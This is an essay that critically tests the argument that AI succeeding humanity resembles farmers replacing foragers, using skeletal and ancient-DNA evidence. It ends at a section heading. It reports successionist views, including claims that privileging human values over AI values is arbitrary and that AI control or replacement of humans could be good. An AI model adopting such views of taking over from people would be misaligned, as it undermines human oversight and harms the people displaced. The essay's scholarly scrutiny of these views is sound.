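# Does the rise of farming support optimism about AI succeeding humanity?

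## The argument from the rise of farming to AI succession

For most of the time humans have existed, they were all foragers, who lived mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. About 11,500 years ago farming began to replace foraging, and farming societies eventually spread over most of the habitable earth. Some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) will bring another change on that scale, usually called succession, in which AI takes over from humans as the main decision-makers, the main inhabitants of the world, or both. The succession analogy is the argument that AI would be to humanity what farmers were to foragers, so anyone who is content with how the first change turned out has reason to be content with the second.

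Matthew Barnett gave the analogy its clearest form in a short essay published on 29 March 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate human work, and previously worked at the research group Epoch AI. He argues that the risks of AI are not fundamentally unique, and he criticises the campaign to pause AI development. People in that campaign often say that they favour technology and growth in general and make an exception only for AI. Barnett first replies that if AI capable of replacing human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more, as simple growth models predict, then AI will eventually drive the vast majority of innovation, and pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880.

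His other reply is about foragers. Pause advocates say that no earlier technology, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons, threatened the survival of the human species. Barnett grants that human extinction would be new but denies that the end of the world would be. Major technologies, he writes, have always destroyed what people thought of as the world while creating another one, and a band of foragers could have looked at farming with the same dread that some people now feel about AI. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

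1. The spread of farming ended the worlds of the foragers who stood in its way. From where they stood, it threatened everything that matters.
2. From a more inclusive point of view the world went on, and the change was good overall.
3. Succession by AI would resemble the spread of farming in the ways that matter. One world would end and a larger one, full of beings whose lives count, would continue.
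4. People today can therefore accept the prospect of succession, as they accept that farming spread.

The numbering is not Barnett's, and part of premise 2 comes from his reply to a critic rather than from the essay. In that reply, he disagrees with the geographer Jared Diamond, who called farming the worst mistake in human history. Barnett thinks, "like most people", that it was good overall despite enormous harms. He ends the essay by saying that he is happy to trade the world he knows for material progress, and glad that his ancestors made the same trade.

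The conclusion depends most on premise 3, which is a moral claim as much as a factual one. A reader who rejects it can accept everything Barnett says about farming and still reject the conclusion. Barnett argues that the end of the human species equals the end of the world only for someone who has already decided not to count non-human and non-biological beings. He expects that excluding them will one day look as arbitrary as excluding people from other cultures does now. Earlier, in his thread of brief posts, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he described the effort to privilege human values over AI values as "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial standpoint, and added that he had little faith in the natural kindness of humans compared with that of an unaligned AI.

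Barnett published two versions of the essay, and only the revised one mentions violence. In the earlier version, he portrays foragers as people with a narrow outlook and predicts that insisting humanity is everything that matters will someday sound like insisting that hunter-gatherers represent the whole world. In the revised version, he concedes that "large-scale violence, wars, slavery, and population replacement" drove entire forager cultures to extinction, and that foragers who saw farming as the end of everything would have been, in an important sense, right. He calls the violence horrible but describes it as the end of particular stories within the universe, which is less than the end of all value.

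The concession does not weaken his argument logically. It even strengthens premise 1, since a world that ended in massacre ended more thoroughly than one whose young people gradually left to farm. But readers who could agree with the earlier version while picturing the loss of a way of life, something like the decline of a craft, now have to picture slavery and the disappearance of peoples.

Barnett expects humans and AIs to coexist peacefully, though his argument does not depend on this prediction. He welcomes efforts to make peace more likely and says it would be a terrible tragedy if AIs turned violent. In his replies, he adds that the arrival of AI will probably be "less calamitous and more peaceful" than the arrival of farming was, though he admits a small but credible risk of human extinction. He says extinction would be very bad but would not be the loss of all value.

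This prediction of peace is hard to reconcile with the analogy. The more closely AI's arrival resembles that of farming, the more reason there is to expect violence like that described in the revised essay. If AI's arrival is going to be peaceful, the analogy fails on the point most people care about, and the reasons to expect peace must come from outside the history of farming. Peace is also a modest thing to predict, since two groups can live side by side without violence while one of them owns all the land.

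### How farming began and spread

The agricultural transition, the replacement of foraging by farming, began independently in several parts of the world. The earliest well-documented case was in the Fertile Crescent, an arc from the Jordan valley through southeastern Turkey to the mountains of western Iran. People there were cultivating cereals and pulses by about 11,500 years ago and herding goats and sheep within roughly another thousand years. Farmers in China domesticated millet and rice between about 10,000 and 8,000 years ago. People in Mexico grew squash about 10,000 years ago and maize by about 9,000 years ago, and highlanders in New Guinea were planting bananas by about 7,000 years ago. Farming also began independently in the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa and eastern North America. All these dates change as excavators find more evidence.

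The word "beginning" also makes the rise of farming sound more sudden than it was. People in the Fertile Crescent sowed wild cereals for many centuries before the plants developed the traits of domesticated crops. They kept hunting and gathering throughout, so nobody in the first hundred generations could have identified the year their people became farmers.

The spread was slow too. Farming reached Greece from Anatolia (now the Asian part of Turkey) about 8,500 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago, a rate of roughly a kilometre a year. It arrived in southern Africa only about 2,000 years ago. When British colonists landed in Australia in 1788, its people still lived mainly by foraging, and a few communities elsewhere still get much of their food that way. "The rise of farming" therefore covers some eleven thousand years of separate encounters. A hunter who met the first cattle-keepers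 on the Danube 7,500 years ago faced neighbours with stone tools and small villages, while a Tasmanian who met sheep farmers in the 1820s faced an empire with guns. The succession analogy treats all of this as one event with one outcome, which is a problem when asking how foragers fared.

### Who gained and who lost

Barnett says he is glad of the trade his ancestors made, but "ancestors" covers people who fared very differently. It helps to distinguish three groups.

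Adopters were foragers who took up farming. Displaced foragers lost their land, independence or lives to incoming farmers. Later descendants, including everyone now alive, were born long afterwards into the world that farming had made.

One family could contain all of these. Imagine an adopter, a woman from a fishing camp who marries into a farming village upstream. Her brothers keep to the old life until the village clears their hunting grounds for wheat, and they die without children. Forty generations later, her descendants eat bread and know nothing about her or her brothers. There is no single answer to whether farming was good for this family. The woman's work and food changed, for better or worse. Her brothers were harmed and got nothing in return. Her descendants, the only ones alive to be asked, benefited greatly and suffered none of the harm.

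Premise 1 is about people like the brothers, and premise 2, for the most part, is about the descendants. Between one premise and the next the argument changes whose life it is measuring. Barnett could reply that this is the purpose of an inclusive point of view, which is supposed to add up everyone's lives and not stop at the losers'. That is a fair reply as far as it goes. It does mean that the gladness of people today is evidence about one group only, and that someone has to find out separately what happened to the others. (Whether any of them made a trade at all is a further dispute, which readers of the essay raised straight away.)

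It is also unclear which group people alive now would belong to. If they use AI to become richer and healthier and keep control of their property and governments, they will resemble the adopters. If AI systems, or the few people who command them, end up with the land and the power, they will resemble the displaced foragers. The later descendants, whose satisfaction with the outcome the analogy relies on, would mostly be others. Barnett expects the great majority of future friendships, discoveries and acts of kindness to take place among digital people, in a world that the word "human" may no longer describe. Without the medical advances he hopes for, nobody alive now can be among those descendants.

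### Two kinds of optimism

Optimism about AI can mean optimism about the future or optimism for the living. The first is the belief that the coming centuries will contain much that is valuable, whoever or whatever enjoys it. The second is the belief that the people alive when the change comes will do well out of it. Either belief can be true without the other. For example, a flourishing civilisation can grow up on land whose earlier owners were murdered, and a generation can live comfortably even if little of value comes after it.

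Barnett is optimistic in both senses, for different reasons. In comments on the same forum, he put the chance that intelligent life goes totally extinct in the twenty-first century at around 1%. He counts AIs as intelligent life, so the other 99% includes worlds in which every human has died and AIs flourish. He argues that animals with backbones have recovered from every mass extinction since they came onto land, and that artificial life could be even hardier. He also points out that even genocides have almost always aimed to destroy rival groups, not all life including the killers. This is a sound reason to think that some intelligent life will be around in a hundred years, but it doesn't reassure people who suspect they may be in the rival group.

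Barnett's case for building AI quickly rests largely on its benefits to the billions of people alive today, rather than on the comparison with farming. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), which appeared two months before the essay on foragers, he cites quicker medical advances, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. (Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now.) He adds a personal reason in the forum comments, where he says that many of his relatives could escape serious illness or death if AI speeds up medicine, but will probably die before it arrives if it is delayed for many years. He finds the case for acceleration strong when he considers people who already exist, but withholds firm judgement when he takes the impartial long view, on which he finds the arguments for delay weak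 and very uncertain.

So the practical case for speed depends on optimism about how people alive today will fare, while the analogy with farming supports optimism about the future. Barnett does not confuse the two. In the essay he uses the analogy only to deny that AI is the first technology to put a world at risk. But readers who conclude that they will be fine because farming turned out fine are going beyond the argument, since the people in the story whose position was most like theirs were the foragers.

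For optimism about the future, the relevant evidence is what came after farming. By very rough estimates, the world had perhaps a few million people when farming began, and it has more than eight billion now. Cities, writing, science and modern medicine all developed in societies that farmers fed. Hardly anyone disputes these facts, and they give premise 2 most of its appeal.

Optimism for the living needs evidence about the people alive during the change. The bones and teeth of early farmers are evidence of how adopters and their children fared. Ancient DNA and burial sites are evidence of what happened to the foragers whom farmers met. Where the prehistoric record runs out, the evidence comes from anthropologists' observations of foragers who live beside farmers today and from written accounts of foragers who lost their land in recent centuries. If any of these sources showed that people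 fared badly, that would not diminish what later civilisation achieved, but later achievements such as twentieth-century antibiotics could not help a forager who had died of a farmer's disease seven thousand years earlier.

### What succession would mean, and who welcomes it

People who argue about AI succession often have different events in mind. In 2026, Rudolf Laine, who writes the newsletter *No Set Gauge*, began a series of essays against successionism, the view that succession by AI would be acceptable or good. Laine says the name comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He distinguishes two things a successionist might favour.

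In control succession, AIs replace humans in making the decisions that steer the world. Laine thinks a mild form of this is entirely reasonable. AI officials might be provably incorruptible, for instance, and could allow kinds of government that are impossible with human bureaucrats. He is troubled by the stronger idea that humans should not make choices or judgments at all, even about the course of their own lives.

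In experiential succession, humans and animals are gone, and AIs are the only beings left who experience anything. Laine attacks the view that such a universe could still have moral worth, perhaps more than the present one.

The history of farming contains many cases that resemble control succession, in which foragers survived the arrival of farmers but lost their say over the land they lived on. It is a much weaker precedent for experiential succession. Whole peoples disappeared, but the people who replaced them had the same capacity for pleasure and grief, and nobody had reason to doubt that they were conscious. Barnett's forecast falls between Laine's two categories, because he expects AIs to become the world's main inhabitants while biological humans survive as a small part of a mostly digital population. Yet when he says that even human extinction would leave value in the universe, he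 assumes that AIs' lives can go well.

Others hold related views. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, a critic of such views, collected statements by several people who hold them in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "our progeny" and "mind children", and described them as ourselves in more potent form. Richard Sutton, a founder of the branch of machine learning called reinforcement learning, compared AIs to children whom parents guide and who then "grow into their own beings". The writer Daniel Faggella hopes for successors that stand above humans as humans stand above rodents. "Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous voice of a movement called effective accelerationism, appeals to physics and holds that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more energy. Many such lists also include Google's co-founder Larry Page, but they rely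 on other people's accounts of an argument he had with Elon Musk, not on anything he has published.

These people do not all want the same thing. Sutton's remark is about control and does not argue for a world without humans. Moravec's is about kinship. If the machines are our children, the family loses nothing when they inherit. Barnett's analogy does not depend on kinship but appeals to a precedent. This makes it unusually testable, unlike the idea that machines are our children, because archaeologists and geneticists can discover errors in a claim about how an earlier succession went.

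Kulveit asks why such views spread, whether or not they are true, though he believes they are false and dangerous. He argues that people who build AI and know the arguments that it may end badly live with an uncomfortable tension, and that a story in which replacement is noble or inevitable relieves it. He quotes a different essay, in which Barnett and two colleagues write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to do it. Kulveit's argument is limited as a criticism of these views, because a comforting belief can still be correct. One reader objected that much the same essay as Kulveit's could be written about the AI safety movement.

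Kulveit more usefully argues that successionists often defend the claim that *some* form of succession might happen one day and even be desirable, but leave their audience believing that whichever form arrives by default will be good. The first claim is easy to grant, since it leaves room for a wiser humanity to choose its heirs after long thought. Farming mainly tests the second, because the societies that replaced foragers spread for thousands of years without anyone choosing them as worthy heirs.

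## What skeletons show about the health of early farmers

If the arrival of farming was good for anyone alive at the time, it should have been good for the people who adopted it, since they kept their land and their lives and presumably wanted what crops and herds offered. They left no written accounts, but some of their bones and teeth survive. Since the 1980s, most specialists who have compared these remains with those of earlier foragers have concluded that the first farmers were shorter and sicker. That conclusion has held up better in some regions than in others, and shorter skeletons with more signs of illness do not always mean worse lives.

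### How illness marks a skeleton

The most common measure of health is height. A child who is hungry or fighting an infection has less energy left for growing, and if this lasts long enough, the child never catches up. The length of the thigh bone gives a reasonable estimate of an adult's height. But genes also affect height. In many modern populations, inherited differences account for about 80% of the variation, so a population can become shorter either because its children eat badly or because shorter people have moved in.

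A serious illness or a hungry season in childhood can leave a permanent groove in the teeth, called an enamel defect, because enamel forms in layers during those years and never repairs itself. Cavities indicate a diet rich in starch and sugar, which bacteria in the mouth turn into acid.

Porous patches on the skull or in the roof of the eye sockets form when the marrow expands, usually after infection, poor nutrition or long illness. A layer of new bone on the shin often means bacteria infected the surrounding tissue. Bones also thicken where they carry loads, so a thigh bone that is much stronger from front to back than from side to side probably belonged to someone who walked long distances.

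Researchers can't identify a disease with much confidence from any one of these signs, and together the signs cover only part of what people mean by health. Reitsema and McIlvaine (2014), in *Reconciling stress and health*, point out that the World Health Organization's definition includes mental and social well-being, which are hard to measure even in living people. Skeletons cannot show, for example, whether early farmers found hoeing boring or felt comforted by a full granary.

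### The worldwide surveys

The modern case against early farming dates from 1984, when the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. The book drew on more than twenty studies of societies moving from foraging to farming. Health had declined in 19 of 21 of these societies. This surprised many people because scholars had attributed the population explosion after farming began to better health. The book's explanations for the decline included seasonal hunger, crop blights, social inequality and dependence on single crops that lacked essential nutrients.

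*Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the studies published since then to see whether the trend held. In most of them, people became shorter as they relied more on farming, on several continents and in periods thousands of years apart. Mummert said in *Dawn of agriculture took toll on health* (Clark, 2011) that the team had looked for studies of whole skeletons because a person could have perfect teeth but serious signs of infection elsewhere.

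This is good evidence that the 1984 result was not a fluke, but it is weaker than "19 of 21" sounds. Armelagos co-wrote the review and co-edited the book, so the second survey was not an independent check on the first. Counting studies also gives a drop of one centimetre the same weight as a drop of ten. And farming usually arrived together with settled life, which causes health problems of its own. Mummert mentioned societies on the coasts of North America where crops may only have added to a diet of seafood. If people there became shorter, the cause may have been living in one place rather than farming.

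### Separating food from ancestry

Researchers can distinguish the effects of poor nutrition on height from those of a change in population by getting height and DNA from the same skeleton. In 2022, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, did this for 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. They estimated each person's height from the long bones and used the DNA to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with tallness in Europeans today. Anyone much shorter than the score predicted had probably had a hard childhood.

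The sample included 46 people from the Neolithic, the period when farming took hold in a region. They were the only group whose average height was below that expected from their genes. Relative to expected height, they were 3.82 cm shorter than the 23 foragers who had lived before farming. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The Neolithic people were also 2.21 cm shorter than people of later periods, and height recovered step by step through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

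Earlier studies had found a much larger drop, of around 10 cm in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because the polygenic score explained only about 8% of the variation in height among these skeletons and so cannot have removed the whole effect of ancestry. When Marciniak and colleagues added broader measures of ancestry to their calculation, the gap between foragers and farmers shrank to 2.82 cm, which chance would produce about 12% of the time. The gap between early farmers and later people almost vanished. They consider this an overcorrection, since the broader measures count some of the same genes twice. Still, the best study of its kind suggests only that early farmers in Europe were probably a few centimetres shorter than their genes would have made them under better conditions, and a larger sample could overturn that.

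Other work with ancient DNA has not settled how much of the drop was genetic. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) reports that European foragers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived. A larger comparison, which Marciniak and colleagues discuss, used 1,159 skeletons and 1,071 genomes, with the skeletons and genomes coming mostly from different people. It found hardly any change in actual or genetic height between the last foragers and the first farmers.

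The disagreement matters a good deal for the succession analogy. If the newcomers were a shorter people, a fall in average height is evidence that a different people now lived there, not that anyone's health got worse.

### Life in an early farming town

Height is only one measure of health, and the best place to see how early farmers lived is Çatalhöyük, a mud-brick town in what is now south-central Turkey. People lived there from about 7100 to 5950 BCE, growing wheat, barley, peas and lentils and herding sheep and goats. At its peak the town had 3,500 to 8,000 inhabitants. *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle* (Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues, 2019) describes the remains of 742 people from the town, most of whom were buried under the floors of houses.

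The townspeople repeatedly replastered their walls and swept their floors, but the town was still dirty. Excavators found human and animal faeces in samples from floors and walls, and parasite eggs in the soil. Rubbish heaps, latrines and animal pens stood close to the houses. Almost everyone had enamel defects on their canine teeth, a sign of at least one period of poor health in childhood. The rate of tooth decay was roughly 10 to 13% in both sexes, as expected for people who lived on bread and porridge. Many also had healed skull fractures, which suggest violence.

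Yet the children's growth in height and weight matched that of well-nourished children today, and as adults they were as tall as other people of the period. *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity* (2021) measured the depth of the grooves in their enamel relative to the normal ridges of the same tooth, and found the defects at Çatalhöyük significantly milder than those of Ice Age foragers or medieval people. Most studies record only whether a groove is present, and by that measure nearly the whole town would appear to have suffered badly.

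Life there became more laborious over the centuries. Thigh bones from the later periods show more walking and heavier work, in both adults and children. The chemistry of sheep bones also shows that the herds were grazing farther and farther from the town. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the inhabitants had used up nearby resources, perhaps while the climate was becoming drier.

Signs of infection, by contrast, became less common. New bone had formed on the shins or other limb bones of 33% of people in the early period, 26% in the middle period and 19% in the late one. The rate was highest when the town was still small, although the usual theory is that crowding spreads disease. Larsen and colleagues attribute this to animal pens and rubbish near the first houses, which is plausible but was proposed after the fact. They saw no sign of tuberculosis or leprosy, both of which spread easily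 in dense populations.

The skeletons from Çatalhöyük can show how farmers' lives changed as their town grew, but not whether farmers were worse off than foragers, because all 742 people came from a farming community.

### Where height held steady or rose

*Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of the claim that farming made people shorter. It estimates the height of 3,507 people from 366 sites in seven regions. It sorts the skeletons by date and place because labels such as "Neolithic" mean different things in different countries. In most regions, people had begun to get shorter before farming began, so farming could not have started the decline there.

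The regions then went separate ways, as the findings of Stock and colleagues show:

| Region | How farming began | What happened to height |
|---|---|---|
| Levant (eastern Mediterranean) | Local people domesticated local plants and animals over thousands of years | Men became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, then held steady; women changed little |
| China | Local domestication, with a long period of mixed foraging and farming | Steady, except for a late fall among women |
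| Southern Europe | Incoming farmers and local adopters, fairly quickly | Fell until about 6,000 years ago, then held steady |
| Central Europe | Mostly incoming farmers | Rose between about 8,000 and 5,000 years ago |
| Northern Europe | Late and slow, with herding and milk important | Rose from about 7,000 years ago |
| Nile Valley | Crops and animals arrived from the Levant | No clear trend |
| South Asia | A mixture of crops from several regions | Fell in both sexes |

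Only southern Europe and South Asia look much like the traditional story. Results from smaller studies also vary. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cite a review with 14 separate analyses in which height declined, but they also describe places where height rose slightly before it fell. Several of the exceptions involve a switch to growing rice in flooded fields, which is exhausting but produces a lot of food.

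Even within one region, the results depend on how researchers group the skeletons. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, compared 407 adults from central and southeastern Europe. They found that early farmers had grown poorly compared with foragers, and that recovery took some 6,000 years. Jay Stock also co-wrote the large survey in which height in central Europe rises. The two results can both be right if the first farmers there were short and their descendants slowly grew taller, but each study on its own gives quite a different impression of what farming did.

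Stock and colleagues suggest that milk may explain the rise in height in the north. Most adults in prehistory could not digest fresh milk. In central and northern Europe, where the crops of the Near East grew badly, people relied more on cattle, and a genetic variant that lets adults digest milk became common. Milk provides energy and contains a hormone that promotes growth. The timing fits, but immigrants from the steppe, who carried genes for tallness, also reached northern Europe and could account for part of the rise.

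If the milk theory is right, the increase in height is less encouraging than it seems. A genetic variant spreads that fast only when the people who lack it die younger or have fewer children, so later populations would have been taller partly because people who could not live on milk died early.

Stock and colleagues also suggest, provisionally, that height was most stable where local people had domesticated their own plants over thousands of years. In the Levant and China, people could keep hunting and gathering while they learned to farm, and their crops already suited the climate. If this is right, the speed of the change, and whether it came from outside, may have mattered as much as farming itself.

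### The osteological paradox

All of the studies so far treat a mark of illness on a bone as evidence of poor health. In 1992, the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued that it may instead be a sign of strength, because bone reacts slowly to disease. Someone who dies of an infection within two weeks leaves an unmarked skeleton, since a lesion takes longer to form. Skeletons with signs of illness may therefore come from people who were strong enough to survive it for some time, while the healthiest-looking skeletons may come from people who were too weak to. This problem is called the osteological paradox.

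Farmers' skeletons can show more disease than foragers' even when both groups fall ill equally often, because an infection marks the bones only of people who survive it long enough. Suppose 40 of 100 children in a foraging band and 40 of 100 in a farming village catch the same serious infection. Among the foragers, 30 die within weeks and 10 live long enough for their bones to change. Among the farmers, who have stored grain and can stay in bed, 10 die within weeks and 30 live long enough. An archaeologist who later digs up all 200 people will find lesions on 10% of the foragers and 30% of the farmers, and might conclude that the farmers were three times as sick, when the foragers were actually three times as likely to die quickly of the infection.

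The same thing can happen with height. Vercellotti, Justus and colleagues (2014) warn that a population may be tall because harsh conditions killed off the weak. Imagine two villages in which half of the children are poorly fed and would grow to 155 cm, while the rest would grow to 165 cm. In the first village, every child survives and the average adult is 160 cm tall. In the second, four out of five of the poorly fed children die before they grow up. For every 100 children born, 10 short adults and 50 tall ones remain, and their average height is just over 163 cm. The village where more children die therefore has adults who are on average more than 3 cm taller, which is nearly the whole difference that Marciniak and colleagues found between European foragers and farmers.

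So the fall in shin lesions at Çatalhöyük, from 33% to 19%, could mean either that fewer people were getting infected or that more infected people were dying before their bones had time to react, and the percentages alone don't show which.

This objection means that we can't read health directly from a count of lesions, but it doesn't make the optimistic reading true. It could explain the whole pattern in the worldwide surveys only if, in place after place, sick foragers died quickly while sick farmers lived longer with their illnesses. That could have happened in some places, since stored food helps people through an illness. But differences in survival don't explain the increase in tooth decay, which rarely kills anyone quickly and results from what people ate.

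The different signs of poor health mostly don't agree with each other, so height and lesions probably don't measure a single thing called health. Marciniak and colleagues checked whether people with enamel defects or porous skulls were shorter than their genes predicted, as they should be if short stature and these marks both reflect a bad childhood. They were shorter by only about 0.9 cm, a difference that chance would produce more than half the time. Height had largely recovered by the Bronze Age, yet 12 of the 13 people from that period with complete enough skulls had at least one of these marks.

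### How numbers grew while health got worse

Most researchers now think that early farming populations grew because birth rates rose. Births can outnumber deaths even when people are in poor health, so this growth does not by itself support the optimistic reading.

A mobile forager has to carry her small children, and she breastfeeds them for years, which makes it harder to conceive again. Settled mothers have much less need to carry their children, and they can wean them earlier onto soft cereal porridge and so become pregnant again sooner. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* (2016) describes the same effect in South Asia, where settling down shortened the time between births and favoured population growth, while growth defects appeared in people's teeth.

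The French researcher Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel called the surge in births the Neolithic demographic transition. He looked for it in cemeteries by measuring the proportion of the dead who were children or teenagers, leaving out the youngest because their fragile bones often disappear. A high proportion usually reflects high fertility more than high mortality, because a growing population has more children for every adult, and so more of those who die are young even if no child's risk has changed. In both Europe and North America, Bocquet-Appel found that the proportion rose when farming arrived. Larsen and colleagues used a similar index at Çatalhöyük and found that the birth rate rose as the town grew and fell as it declined. Mothers there weaned their children at about three.

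A small increase in births can more than offset an increase in deaths. Suppose a forager woman has five children on average and 40% of them survive to become parents. Those two replace her and her partner, so the population stays the same size. Now suppose a farmer has six children but only 35% survive, because of dirty water and a poor diet. That makes 2.1, so the population grows by 5% each generation and is seven times as large after forty generations, or about a thousand years. Yet the farmer's children are more likely to die before becoming parents, and she loses nearly four of them on average, compared with three for the forager.

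These figures are invented, but they show why farmers' success as a population is poor evidence about how they lived. A village can grow by 5% in a generation, too slowly for anyone living there to notice, while its mothers suffer the loss of more children.

The risk of infection probably did rise. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* (2022) describes the Neolithic as the start of the first epidemiological transition (a lasting change in what people die of), in which infectious disease increased sharply. Larger settlements and close contact with livestock helped microbes spread.

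Rising fertility could also explain why early farmers were short. Wells and Stock argue that farming shifted some of the body's limited energy from growth to reproduction and fighting infections. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) found a pattern of this kind in the central Mediterranean, where early farmers had smaller bodies while their population was growing. It gives disease in early life and a trade-off between growth and childbearing as possible causes. If the trade-off was the main cause, a short farmer was not necessarily sick, since she may have used energy for pregnancy that a forager would have used to grow taller.

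That would make the verdict on farming less negative, but not positive. Farming could spread because it produced more people, whether or not those people were better off. Barnett's claim that the change was good overall has to rest mostly on the billions of people who came later, because the skeletons of the first farmers offer little support for it.

### Whose skeletons these are

Nearly all of this evidence concerns farmers and their descendants. The foragers serve as a baseline. Many of them lived long before any farmers arrived nearby, so their bones are evidence of how foragers lived without farmers around. The 23 foragers in the sample of Marciniak and colleagues, for example, span some 30,000 years.

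Not all early farmers had switched from foraging. In much of Europe, the people in early farming cemeteries were largely immigrants or the children of immigrants, whose families had been farming for generations. The clearest cases of local foragers becoming farmers are in the Levant and China, where Stock and colleagues found the least change in height once farming was under way. So adopting farming may have harmed health less than the worldwide surveys suggest. It probably led to worse teeth and more infections, and in some places the loss of a few centimetres of height.

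Few of the foragers displaced by farmers appear in the skeletal record. Many must have died where no archaeologist has dug, and those whose bones survive may look healthy. If a hunter ate well as a boy, grew tall and died at twenty-five in a fight over a river valley, then by every measure of growth and nutrition his skeleton would count as evidence that foragers were healthy. Nothing in his remains would show that farmers took the valley unless the blow that killed him struck bone.

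## What ancient DNA and burial sites show about the foragers whom farmers met

Displaced foragers left few skeletons, so geneticists study the more numerous remains of the people who later lived on their land. They can estimate how much of a later farmer's DNA came from local foragers. If nearly all of it did, the foragers' own children became the farmers, whereas a share close to zero means the foragers had few descendants there, for whatever reason. The forager share is low in most of Europe.

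### How geneticists measure ancestry

An ancestry share is the fraction of a person's or population's genome inherited from a given earlier population. Geneticists can estimate it because groups that live apart for thousands of years come to differ in how common many genetic variants are. Suppose a certain variant is on 80% of early farmers' chromosomes, 20% of foragers', and 65% of those from a later village. The village's figure is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75 of the way from the foragers' to the farmers', so the estimate from this variant alone is 75% farmer ancestry.

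One variant is a poor guide, because frequencies also change by chance, so researchers use hundreds of thousands. The usual method, called qpAdm, brings in outsiders such as Han Chinese and Papuans. For four populations, it multiplies the difference in a variant's frequency between the first two by the difference between the last two, and averages the result over all the variants. This average is called f4. If the village V is a mixture of farmers F and foragers H, then for any two outsiders X and Y:

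f4(V, H; X, Y) = α × f4(F, H; X, Y)

Here α is the village's share of farmer ancestry. Each pair of outsiders gives a separate estimate of α, and if the estimates disagree too much, the village was not a simple mixture of the farmers and foragers. The farmers and foragers in the calculation can be close relatives of the villagers' actual ancestors rather than the ancestors themselves.

DNA also contains evidence of when two groups mixed. Chromosomes exchange pieces every time parents pass them on, so unbroken stretches of forager DNA get shorter with each generation. A farmer with long stretches therefore had a recent forager ancestor. Mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother and the Y chromosome passes only from father to son, so they help to separate women's history from men's.

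For over a century, archaeologists argued about whether farming spread because farmers moved or because foragers imitated them. Polished axes look the same either way, but the first farmers' DNA should differ. A region's first farmers would be genetically similar to its last foragers if foragers had learned to farm, or to farmers from hundreds of kilometres away if migrants had brought farming.

*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) uses simulations to explore how a few converts at each stage of farming's advance add up. Suppose that each time farmers advance 100 km, local converts make up 5% of the new settlements. After 3,000 km, only about 21% of the settlers' ancestry (0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times) comes from the original farmers, although 95% of the settlers at every stage came from farming families.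 Local ancestry in early farmers therefore doesn't prove that farming spread mainly by imitation. Foreign ancestry is much better evidence of migration.

### Replacement in Britain and Denmark

Britain is one of the clearest cases of local foragers leaving little ancestry among the farmers who followed them. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of six British foragers with those of 67 people from the farming period that followed. On average, about 74% of the farmers' ancestry came from early farmers of the Aegean region. Most of the rest came from foragers on the continent. Early farmers in Spain already had much of this forager ancestry, and the British farmers had only about 10% more. In Wales and in southwestern and central England, there is little sign that the newcomers mixed with local people. The clearest exception is western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille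 Cave had forager ancestors roughly four generations back, recently enough that the mixing probably happened in Britain.

The farmers arrived between about 3975 and 3722 BCE and had reached all the regions studied within about four centuries. Brace and colleagues suggest that Britain may have had few foragers before the farmers came, and that the farmers had already learned on the continent how to farm in a northern climate. The study sampled only six foragers, spread over more than four thousand years. A larger sample would probably not change the result much, because it depends mainly on how little local forager ancestry the 67 farmers had.

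In Denmark, the sea fed many foragers, and some of them lived all year round in large coastal settlements, so low numbers can't be the explanation there. They went on foraging for more than a thousand years after farming reached central Europe. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, found hardly any genetic change among them over some 4,500 years. Then, about 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation changed together. The new farmers had 10 to 35% forager ancestry, which is high for Europe, but they had brought nearly all of it with them. Local foragers contributed less than about 10%, and only to some farmers, most of whom lived at least five centuries after the first farmers arrived.

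Dragsholm Man, who lived around the time farming arrived, is one of the clearest known examples of a local forager joining the farmers. He had forager ancestry, but he ate as farmers did and was buried with farmers' goods. Others with forager ancestry lived on for decades and perhaps centuries, but Allentoft and colleagues do not know how the rest disappeared. They suggest that farming may have taken so long to arrive because the foragers were numerous and able to defend their territory. If so, the foragers delayed the outcome by a thousand years but did not change it much.

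About a thousand years later, people whose ancestors had herded animals on the steppe north of the Black Sea arrived in Denmark and replaced most of the farmers in turn. The earlier farmers contributed only 3 to 18% of the ancestry of the people who came next. In Britain the replacement was even more thorough, at 90 to 100%. This complicates the idea of being glad that one's ancestors took up farming, because the farmers who took Britain from its foragers are mostly not the ancestors of the people who live there now.

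### Slow mixing in central Europe and Spain

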